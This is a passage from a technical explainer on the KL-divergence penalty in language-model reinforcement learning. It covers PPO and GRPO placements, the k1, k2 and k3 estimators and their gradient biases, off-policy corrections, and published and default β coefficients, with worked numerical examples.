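A likely explanation is that the two terms measure drift on different text. The KL penalty averages over the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so an ability those prompts rarely require can deteriorate without adding much to the penalty. The pretraining term averages over documents the policy did not write. Maximising their log-probability is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from their distribution to the policy, so the term resembles forward KL, with documents in place of the reference model's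 samples.

The extra term doubled the training time because the developers used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning response. With four, the model's predictions on pretraining text often got worse during the run. In early tests, using 32 led to better human ratings but took several times as long. Even with the term, doubling the length of a run on the small model lowered scores on both benchmarks to slightly below GPT-3's.

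### GRPO: the penalty in the loss

GRPO computes the advantages of a group of $G$ responses from their rewards alone:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r(x,y_i)-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With $T_i$ for the length of response $i$ and the same clipped term $L$ as in PPO, GRPO maximises

$$\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{L(r_{i,t},\hat A_i)-\beta\,(u_{i,t}-1-\log u_{i,t})\Big\}\Big]$$

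where

$$u_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}$$

Here $u$ depends on the reference model and also on the current policy, so gradients flow through the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty in the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple. Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2026) restate the same objective in *iGRPO* before extending it, so it was still a standard form of GRPO two years later.

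GRPO moves the penalty from the reward into the loss, where it sits outside the clipped term. The penalty therefore still produces a gradient when clipping removes a token's reward gradient. It also applies to each token separately, so an early token isn't penalized for later drift. GRPO recomputes the policy's log-probabilities in the penalty at every update, while PPO keeps the same log-ratios for the whole batch.

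Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. If one of 64 responses is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the division multiplies the weight of the reward by about eight and leaves the weight of the penalty unchanged. If all 64 responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The penalty is then the only source of gradient on that prompt, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference.

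### Three estimates of KL from sampled tokens

Both algorithms estimate the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three formulas for doing this. In terms of the ratio $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t)$, they are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

PPO's penalty is k1, with the sampling policy as $\pi_\theta$, and GRPO's is k3. In the three-token example they take these values:

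| Token | Policy | $u$ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.15 | 2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Average under the policy | | | **0.203** | **0.172** | **0.203** |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.551 | 0.187 | 0.332 |

The true reverse KL is 0.203 nats, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is too low. But k1 is noisy. It is negative for two of the three tokens, even though a KL divergence can't be negative, and Amini and colleagues note that an average of such samples can also be negative.

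The k3 estimator is k1 plus $u-1$. Under the policy, $u$ averages to 1, because multiplying each token's $u$ by its probability under the policy gives its reference probability, and the reference probabilities sum to 1. The added term therefore averages to zero, so k3 has the same mean as k1. Adding $u-1$ reduces the noise because it tends to be large and positive when k1 is most negative. For token C it adds 3 to −1.386, and for token A it subtracts 0.375 from 0.470.

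k3 is never negative because the curve $\log u$ lies below the straight line $u-1$ everywhere except at $u=1$, where they touch. k3 is the vertical gap between them. It is zero only when the policy and the reference give the sampled token the same probability.

k3 improves on k1 most when the two models are close. If $u=1+\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, then k1 is about $-\varepsilon$ and k3 is about $\varepsilon^2/2$. The KL divergence is also of order $\varepsilon^2$, so k1's noise is much larger than the quantity it estimates. Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the true value for k1, 1.73 times for k2 and 1.7 times for k3, and k2's average was off by 25%.

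That trend can reverse when the policy almost abandons a token that the reference still uses. If the example policy changes to (0.8, 0.199, 0.001), the true KL is 0.289, and token C has $u=200$ and a k3 of about 194. The standard deviation of k3 is 6.1, compared with 0.39 for k1, because two-thirds of k3's average comes from a token that appears about once in a thousand draws. The k3 estimate is about 0.095 for a batch without token C and very large for a batch with several copies.

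Both k1 and k3 estimate the reverse KL only if the tokens come from the policy whose probabilities appear in the formula. Hatamizadeh and colleagues state this condition for k3. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average over tokens from another source is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. In the extreme case where the tokens in the original example come from the reference, k3 averages 0.462, although the reverse KL is 0.203 and the forward KL is 0.250. In GRPO, the condition holds at the first update on a batch, then holds less closely as the policy moves away from the sampling policy.

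A developer can remove the sampling noise at each position by computing the KL divergence from the full next-token distributions. In the example, this would give 0.203 whichever token the policy drew. However, it requires each model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2, while k1 and k3 need only one probability per model. Even a good estimate of the KL divergence does not guarantee a good training signal. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that unbiased estimates can produce biased gradients.

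### REINFORCE-style methods, sums and averages

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without PPO's value network or clipping. Its leave-one-out version, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. *REBEL* (2024), which compares a new algorithm with PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, includes the penalty in the reward as a log-ratio for the whole response. Suppose two responses both score 1, their log-ratios are 5 nats and 1 nat, and β is 0.05. Their penalised rewards are 0.75 and 0.95, so RLOO gives them advantages of −0.20 and +0.20. Every token in the first response becomes less likely, including tokens on which the policy and the reference agree. GRPO would give both responses an advantage of zero and penalise drift only through the separate KL term.

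The penalty can go in the reward or the loss, whichever baseline is used. Shah and colleagues used RLOO's baseline with the penalty in the reward in some runs and in the loss in others. In the experiments in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), however, PPO had the penalty in the reward and GRPO had it in the loss, as is usual for each. Any difference between PPO and GRPO in such a comparison could come from the placement of the penalty as well as from PPO's value network.

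Developers must also decide whether to sum the penalty over a response's tokens or average it. The KL divergence for whole responses is a sum. At 0.203 nats per token and a β of 0.02, the summed penalty is about 0.04 for a 10-token response and 4.1 for a 1,000-token response, while the averaged penalty is about 0.004 for both. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the longer response's summed penalty is about four times that reward. Summing also tends to favour short responses, because the expected penalty at each additional token is zero or more.

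GRPO's division by length, by contrast, applies to the reward term as well as the penalty, so within one response it doesn't change how much reward offsets one nat of divergence. But it gives each token in a 1,000-token response a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 10-token response. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that the variant Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

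### What the reference model costs

A reference model takes up memory, but much less than a model in training. InstructGPT's developers stored weights as 2-byte numbers, kept 4-byte master copies for training, and used the Adam optimiser, which maintains two running averages for every weight. If each average takes 4 bytes and each gradient takes 2, a weight in training needs 16 bytes. A frozen weight needs 2. These assumptions give the following estimates, which leave out the memory for intermediate calculations and for generating text:

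| Component | PPO, all models with 7 billion parameters | GRPO with a verifier, 7 billion parameters | InstructGPT's largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 112 GB | 112 GB | 2,800 GB |
| Reference model | 14 GB | 14 GB | 350 GB |
| Value network | 112 GB | None | 96 GB |
| Reward model | 14 GB | None | 12 GB |

The reference model takes up about 6% of total memory in the 7-billion-parameter PPO run and 11% in the GRPO run, where removing it leaves a single model to manage. If the developer trains only a small set of added weights, the reference needs almost no extra memory, because switching those weights off restores the original model.

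The penalty requires the reference model to run one forward pass over every sampled response. A common rule of thumb is 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token in a forward pass and 6 in a training step. Generating a token therefore takes 2, scoring it with the reference takes 2, and one update takes 6, so the reference accounts for a fifth of the computation. The reference never changes within a batch, so several updates can reuse its probabilities. With four updates, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs, its share falls to 7%. Its share of the elapsed time is usually even smaller, because the reference can process all the tokens of a response in parallel, while the policy has to generate them one at a time.

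The penalty's overhead is therefore moderate, and much smaller than that of InstructGPT's pretraining term. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's paper on its reasoning model, reports that the penalty also slows learning, which would make the overhead harder to justify.

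## Which form of the penalty has the right gradient, and does it matter?

The penalty changes a model's weights through its gradient. An estimator can have the correct average value but an incorrect average gradient, as GRPO's k3 penalty does. Whether this error harms a run depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, because some incorrect forms behave almost like the correct one when the policy is close to the reference.

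### Two parts of the gradient

Reverse KL is an average over text that the policy itself generates. A change in the weights therefore alters both the quantity being averaged and how often each token turns up. Take a single token choice, and let $K(y)$ be any estimator whose average under the policy equals the reverse KL. The product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)K(y)=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta K(y)+\sum_y K(y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)$$

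Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, both sums are averages over the policy's samples:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta K(y)\big]}_{\text{estimator part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[K(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling part}}$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) calls these the path-wise and score-function derivatives. With the KL in the loss, the software differentiates the formula for the sampled tokens but can't differentiate through the sampling, so it computes only the estimator part. With the KL in the reward, the software treats $K(y)$ as a constant that scales the policy gradient, so it computes only the sampling part. Each placement omits one part of the gradient, and the result is correct only if that part is zero.

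The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, which is enough to determine in most cases whether a form of the penalty has the right gradient. The average is zero because it equals $\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$, the gradient of a sum that always equals 1.

For k1, which is $\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference term is constant, so the gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero. The whole KL gradient therefore comes from the sampling part, and k1 in the reward is unbiased. In the loss, k1 applies no penalty on average. Each update lowers the probability of the token the policy drew, by an amount that doesn't depend on the reference, and these updates cancel out except for noise.

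For k3, which is $u-1-\log u$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, differentiating gives $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. The 1 averages to zero, which leaves

$$-\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO's penalty estimates one divergence and minimises the other.

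The k2 estimator's value is biased, but differentiating $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$ gives $-\log u\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is exactly the term that k1 contributes when it is placed in the reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach this result in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* by rewriting every form of the penalty as a coefficient on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. They argue that GRPO's designers chose k3 because it is a good numerical estimate and overlooked how it behaves as a loss.

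### The five forms in the three-token example

In the running example, the reference is (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and the policy is (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). A model computes these probabilities from one score per token, called a logit. The table gives the average gradient of each form of the penalty with respect to the three logits. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive entry lowers a token's logit and a negative entry raises it.

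| Form | Coefficient on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | $-\log u$ | +0.214 | −0.134 | −0.079 |
| k2 in the loss | $-\log u$ | +0.214 | −0.134 | −0.079 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | $1-u$ | +0.300 | −0.150 | −0.150 |
| k3 in the reward | $u-1-\log u$ | −0.086 | +0.016 | +0.071 |

The first two rows match the true gradient of the reverse KL. k3 in the loss also pushes the policy towards the reference, but its gradient is almost twice as large as the true one on C, the token whose probability has fallen most relative to the reference.

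The last row has the wrong sign for every token. The policy already overuses A, and this penalty makes A even more likely. Because k3 is never negative, subtracting it from the reward can penalize a token but never give it a bonus. Token C has the largest k3 value, 1.614, because the policy underuses it, so the penalty makes C even rarer. k1 is negative for C, so it correctly makes C more likely. In general, the average gradient of k3 in the reward is the reverse KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient, so whether it restrains the policy depends on which of the two is larger.

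Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss therefore gives the right gradient, because the two forward KL terms cancel (the last two rows of the table add up to the first).

Tang and Munos show that k3's effect in the loss is an accident. The term $u-1$ is there only to reduce noise, and since it averages to zero, multiplying it by any number $\lambda$ leaves the KL estimate unbiased. But the expected gradient is then $\lambda$ times the forward KL gradient, so setting $\lambda$ to 2 would double the penalty and setting it to 0 would remove it. They regard such losses as a bug and warn that the bug may affect open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct.

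The error also changes the policy that training moves toward. In a toy problem with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that using k3 in the loss led to the optimum of the forward-KL objective. At β = 0.1 in the earlier pass/fail example, that optimum succeeds 92% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the reverse-KL optimum.

### One token or the whole response

The derivation so far covers one token. A response has many, and an early token affects the KL at every later position because it changes the text that the later tokens follow. For a whole response, the gradient of the reverse KL is

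$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\sum_{s\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s)}\Big]$$

Each token's coefficient includes its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Earlier log-ratios drop out because their contributions to the gradient average to zero. PPO produces this pattern when the penalty is in the reward and later rewards count in full. A token-level loss keeps only the token's own log-ratio, the term $s=t$. Using k2 in the loss therefore gives only part of the gradient for a whole response, although it matches k1 in the reward for a single token.

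Suppose the first token is X or Y, and the policy and the reference each give both options a probability of one half. After X, the two models continue identically. After Y, they differ at the next token, with a KL of 0.203 nats. The KL for the whole response is the average of the two cases, 0.101 nats, so the policy could reduce it by choosing Y less often. Putting k1 in the reward encourages this, but a token-level loss does not, because the two models agree about the first token.

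k3 in the loss has a further complication. It takes the preceding text from the policy and then, in effect, averages the next token over the reference. The forward KL for whole responses would take the preceding text from the reference as well. Tang and Munos conclude that the token-level k3 loss doesn't give even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses. "Token-level forward KL" is the accurate description.

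### Why the error can go unnoticed

When the policy is close to the reference, the two directions of KL have nearly the same gradient. If the example policy were (0.52, 0.29, 0.19), the reverse KL gradient would be (0.0200, −0.0101, −0.0099) and the forward KL gradient (0.0200, −0.0100, −0.0100). A developer using k3 in the loss would see almost no difference early in a run.

Tang and Munos tested both regimes. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with a reward for matching the known answer. They plotted reward against KL from the reference. The curves for k3 in the loss and for the correct gradient were similar, including at β = 0.001, so both gave about the same reward for a given amount of drift. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward per nat at every value of β, as expected, because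 it doesn't penalise drift.

In the second regime they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them, with no other reward. The two models started far apart. Using k3 in the loss reduced the reverse KL only slightly, while the correct token-level gradient reduced it steadily. The gradient for whole responses reduced it faster still, and it fell even faster when they cut the noise in that gradient, either by subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses or by dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens.

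Imitating a larger model is an unusual use of the KL term, because the KL is the entire objective and the developer wants it to reach zero. But long reasoning runs also let a policy move far from its reference, and Tang and Munos suggest, though they didn't test it, that the choice of divergence might matter there.

### Training with each configuration

Shah and colleagues ran a broader test in *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025, since revised). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO's baseline, five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response. All samples came from the current policy, so any bias came from the form of the penalty.

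| Configuration | Average gradient | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL for the whole response | Stable | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β | Unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

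The collapses are consistent with the sign error in the three-token example, although Shah and colleagues attribute them more generally to high bias and variance. In a small model of binary sequences, where they could compute the gradient exactly, putting k3 in the reward gave the largest bias of the four.

The results for k1 in the loss are less consistent. In theory these runs should match a run without a penalty, and the stable ones did. The noise scales with β, so larger coefficients should cause more instability, yet the Llama model was unstable at β = 0.05 and stable at 0.1. For Qwen, the paper's text describes the run at β = 0.1 as stable, but a figure caption describes it as unstable. Chance probably played some part in which runs failed.

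Comparing the two stable forms is more useful, since they are the usual choices for PPO and GRPO. After 250 training steps, Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Both models did better with k1 in the reward. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on the science questions. For Llama, it was 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. A relative gain of 19% would raise a score of 50 to about 59.5.

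The reversal makes it hard to say that the correct gradient specifically helps a model generalise. A follow-up with Qwen gives better evidence that the gradient itself matters. Shah and colleagues trained for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient unbiased for either one. All three unbiased configurations beat k3 in the loss alone, where it has only half its gradient. k1 in the reward was best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was best on science.

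Shah and colleagues tried to explain the gap in scores but couldn't. The policy trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL, and the policy trained with k1 in the reward had lower entropy, but neither fact explains the gap.

Part of the answer may be that the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts under the two penalties, because one is measured over the whole response and the other token by token. Scores in these experiments fell as β rose, so a form that restrained the policy less at the same β would look better for that reason alone. Tang and Munos compared rewards at equal KL and found hardly any difference between the two. The papers also differ in how they tested the models, so this doesn't settle the matter, but a comparison on held-out tasks at equal KL would be more informative than another sweep of β.

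On one task, CodeIO, Shah and colleagues found that every form of the penalty did worse than none. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict a program's output from its input, or the reverse, without running the code, using 15,000 generated problems and β = 0.1. Using k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward tended to hurt performance. An unbiased gradient ensures that training follows the penalised objective, but that may not be the best objective for the task.

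The result was different when training was asynchronous. In asynchronous training, some processors generate responses while others update the policy, so the policy often trains on responses from a copy several updates old. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training became unstable without a penalty. Of the four forms of the penalty, only k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept it stable. In the final evaluations of the MATH run, k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss.

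A penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, a tenth of the smallest value in the on-policy sweep, was enough to prevent the instability. The experiments cover models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, three training tasks and responses of at most 4,096 tokens. Results could differ for much larger models or longer responses.

### The weight missing from GRPO's term

All four forms are biased in an asynchronous run, because the derivations above assume that the current policy generated the tokens. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever GRPO makes several updates on one batch.

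Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, traced the error to a missing factor. GRPO multiplies its advantage by the importance ratio, which corrects for the age of the samples, but subtracts k3 without any such weight. Their corrected penalty is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,\big(u_t-1-\log u_t\big)$$

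The ratio does more than correct for old samples. It depends on the current weights, so when the software differentiates the product, the ratio supplies the sampling part that k3 in the loss otherwise lacks. Writing $w_t$ for the ratio, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(w_t\,k_3)=w_t\big[(u_t-1-\log u_t)+(1-u_t)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)=-w_t\log u_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)$$

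The forward KL terms cancel, leaving the reverse KL coefficient. This happens even at the first update on a batch, when every ratio equals 1, because the ratios still have non-zero gradients.

Suppose the tokens in the running example came from an older policy, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). GRPO's unweighted term would have an average gradient of (0.45, −0.16, −0.29), while the correct gradient is still (0.21, −0.13, −0.08). C appears twice as often in the old samples as it would under the current policy, and each sample of C pushes the policy strongly towards the reference. The weighted form gives the correct gradient exactly.

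The correction also reduces extreme updates. As a token's probability under the policy falls towards zero, GRPO's coefficient $1-u$ grows without limit in magnitude. For a token that is 200 times as likely under the reference as under the policy, the coefficient is −199. With the weight included and a ratio of 1, it is −5.3. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a blog post about that model's technical report, DeepSeek's developers added an importance-ratio correction to k3 because the standard form produced unbounded gradients when the policy's probability was far below the reference's. This was one of three changes they made to stabilise large-scale GRPO training. DeepSeek had introduced the uncorrected term less than two years earlier in *DeepSeekMath*.

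Other researchers have proposed equivalent fixes for samples from the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) multiplies k3 by a ratio that always equals 1 but has a nonzero gradient, and calls the result K3++. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) defines "k3+", which reports k3's value but uses k2's gradient. On these samples, both produce the same update for each token as k2 in the loss, so the k3 value changes only the number in the training log. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that k2's gradient is also biased on samples from an older policy, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

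It is hard to tell how much the missing weight hurts performance in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025, a 30-question competition. Their method's best score was 52%, compared with 41% for GRPO and 47% for DAPO, a GRPO variant without a KL penalty. But they also changed GRPO's clipping, filtered out prompts that were too easy or too hard, penalised overlong answers, and periodically replaced the reference with the current policy, so the scores are evidence for the whole recipe. Replacing the reference also means that the penalty measures drift from a recent policy, much as a trust region does. Neither direction of KL was clearly better. Among the versions without the REINFORCE-style loss, forward KL had the higher peak score on AIME 2024 (62% against 53%), but reverse KL was slightly ahead on AIME 2025.

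### Two ways to make old samples safe

The weighted penalty is exact only for the choice of the next token, because the text before that token still comes from the older policy. Correcting for the whole response requires multiplying the importance ratios of all its tokens, and this product varies so much that a few responses would dominate each update. For a 1,000-token response, the product is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99.

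In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) use a weaker condition than an unbiased gradient. They call an update consistent if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged once training has reached it. For a broad class of updates on old samples, they prove that only two methods are consistent. One uses the product of ratios. The other puts the KL penalty in the reward and uses a baseline equal to the average penalised reward under the optimal policy.

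The second route follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Rearranging it gives

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\beta\log Z$$

The right-hand side is the same for every response to a prompt. For example, with the pass/fail reward, a reference success rate of 0.2 and β = 0.5, a correct answer has a log-ratio of 1.18 under the optimal policy, so its penalised reward is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. A wrong answer has a log-ratio of −0.82, so its penalised reward is 0 + 0.41 = 0.41. Subtracting the group's average makes every advantage zero, so the update is zero whichever policy generated the responses. Without the penalty, correct answers would still score 1 and wrong ones 0, and old samples would keep pushing the policy away from the optimum.

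The penalty therefore makes training on old samples consistent without the product of ratios, a purpose unrelated to keeping the model fluent or honest. The argument applies when k1 is in the reward and the developer recomputes the log-ratios as the policy changes. PPO usually computes them once per batch, which doesn't quite meet that condition. GRPO doesn't meet it either, because its penalty is a separate loss term and never enters the advantage.

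Consistency doesn't guarantee that training will reach the optimal policy. Cao and colleagues bound how far the learned policy falls short, but the basic bound requires the old samples to cover the responses of every policy that training might consider. A lower coefficient also weakens the penalty's influence on the advantages, and at β = 0 the second route disappears. The asynchronous runs by Shah and colleagues partly agree with the theory, because k1 in the reward stabilised training and gave the better final scores. However, k3 in the loss also stabilised training, which the theory doesn't explain.

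## What coefficients are used, and how are they set?

Published values of β range from 0.001 to 0.1 in recipes that keep the penalty. This range is partly due to differences in what β multiplies, so a larger coefficient does not always keep the policy closer to the reference model. Some developers copy an earlier value or run a sweep. Others change β during training, either to reach a target divergence or on a fixed schedule.

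### Published values

Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and 0.03 for Reddit posts. The main runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, also on Reddit posts, used 0.05. OpenAI's researchers chose β for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) in what they call an "ad-hoc" way, to bring the KL divergence into a range they considered reasonable. Most of their runs used 0.02, after earlier trials of 0.01 and 0.03. InstructGPT's default was also 0.02.

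Later experiments on Reddit summaries often reused a coefficient of 0.05. *REBEL* used it for PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used it as the default.

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a similar coefficient, 0.04, but some later reasoning recipes use far less. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a documentation page for its training library TRL, lists settings for reproducing published methods. In August 2026 it gave β = 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a distributed network of volunteers' machines, and β = 0 for the GRPO variants DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO. *DeepSeekMath* does specify β, but the page describes the paper as giving no settings and suggests DeepSeek-R1's instead. A developer who copies them trains with a fortieth of the original coefficient.

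Some recent papers still use larger values. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used β = 0.1 to train a 7-billion-parameter model that rates research papers according to the citations they later receive. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) lowered β from 0.005 to zero while training a model to write database queries.

| Recipe | Year | Reward | Placement | Estimator | β |
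|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 2019 | Reward model | Reward | k1 | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit) |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Reward model | Reward | k1 | 0.05 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | Reward model | Reward | k1 | 0.02 in most runs |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Reward model | Reward | k1 | 0.02 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | 2024 | Reward model | Loss | k3 | 0.04 |
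| *REBEL*, PPO baseline | 2024 | Reward model | Reward | k1 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, as listed by Hugging Face | 2025 | Verifiable | Loss | k3 | 0.001 |
| Rasool and colleagues | 2026 | Formula based on citation counts | Loss | Log-ratio of the whole response | 0.1 |
| Kakkar and colleagues | 2026 | Verifiable, several parts | Loss | Not stated | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0 |

### Library defaults

Many developers train with their library's default β. According to Lambert, the open-instruct library in August 2026 applied a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, an undated guide to the company's Tinker training service, gives a default of 0, which means no penalty, but recommends starting at 0.05. It describes 0.01 as light regularisation and warns that 0.1 or more may slow reward growth.

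A coefficient of 0.05 appears in open-instruct, Tinker and *REBEL*, but it multiplies a different quantity in each. Open-instruct applies it to a term in the loss, *REBEL* to a log-ratio in the reward, and Tinker to an adjustment of each token's advantage.

### Why the same β can mean different things

Suppose a policy writes a 500-token response and drifts from the reference model by 0.02 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. If the developer sums the penalty over tokens and subtracts it from the reward, a β of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.5, which is half the value of a correct answer under a pass/fail reward. If the developer averages over tokens before subtracting, a β of 0.04 lowers the reward by only 0.0008, which is practically negligible.

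A GRPO training log would show the same 0.0008 beside advantages near 1, but there the number is misleading, because GRPO also divides the reward term by the response's length. Ten nats at β = 0.04 therefore weigh as much as 0.4 of advantage. GRPO's advantages are in standard deviations of the group's rewards, so in units of the original reward the coefficient is

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\beta\,\sigma$$

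where $\sigma$ is that standard deviation. With a pass/fail reward, $\sigma$ is 0.5 if half the group is correct and 0.12 if one response in 64 is.

| How the penalty enters | β | Cost of 10 nats over 500 tokens, in units of a 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward, summed over tokens | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| In the reward, averaged over tokens | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| In GRPO's loss, half the group correct | 0.04 | 0.2 |
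| In GRPO's loss, one response in 64 correct | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| In GRPO's loss, half the group correct | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The GRPO rows apply when responses are of equal length and the policy is still close enough to the reference for k3 to have nearly the right gradient. In these rows, the same β gives a different penalty relative to the reward on each prompt, and the penalty is weakest on prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves. If the developer puts the penalty in the reward and standardises afterwards, both are scaled by the same factor, so β gives the penalty the same weight relative to the reward on every prompt.

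Dividing by $\sigma$ also removes the effect of the reward's scale. Rasool and colleagues clip their rewards to a range from 1 to 14, and Kakkar and colleagues add up components worth at most 3.8. Both standardise the advantages, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change the balance between the reward and the KL term. Without standardisation, a β of 0.1 with a 13-point reward range would restrain a policy about as much as a β of 0.008 with a one-point range.

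In PPO the units of reward usually do matter. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have a variance of 1 over the reference model's samples, so at β = 0.1 the penalty for 10 nats of divergence equals one standard deviation of reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* only shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The loss used to train its reward model sets the scale of the scores, and a summary that scores one point higher than another is predicted to be preferred 73% of the time. At β = 0.05, the penalty for 10 nats is half a point. The gain in reward offsets that penalty if the reward model predicts that people will choose the new summary over the old one 62% of the time.

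A smaller coefficient can produce a larger total penalty when responses are longer. If a policy drifts from its reference model by 0.02 nats per token, a 50-token summary drifts by 1 nat, giving a penalty of 0.05 at β = 0.05. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning drifts by 200 nats, which in GRPO's loss at β = 0.001, a coefficient fifty times smaller, is equivalent to 0.2 of advantage. The small β in DeepSeek-R1 therefore doesn't by itself show that the penalty was weak, though the penalty wasn't necessarily strong either, because long responses may drift less per token than short ones.

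Thinking Machines uses yet another formula:

$$\hat A_t'=\hat A+\beta\,\big(\overline{\mathrm{KL}}-\mathrm{KL}_t\big)$$

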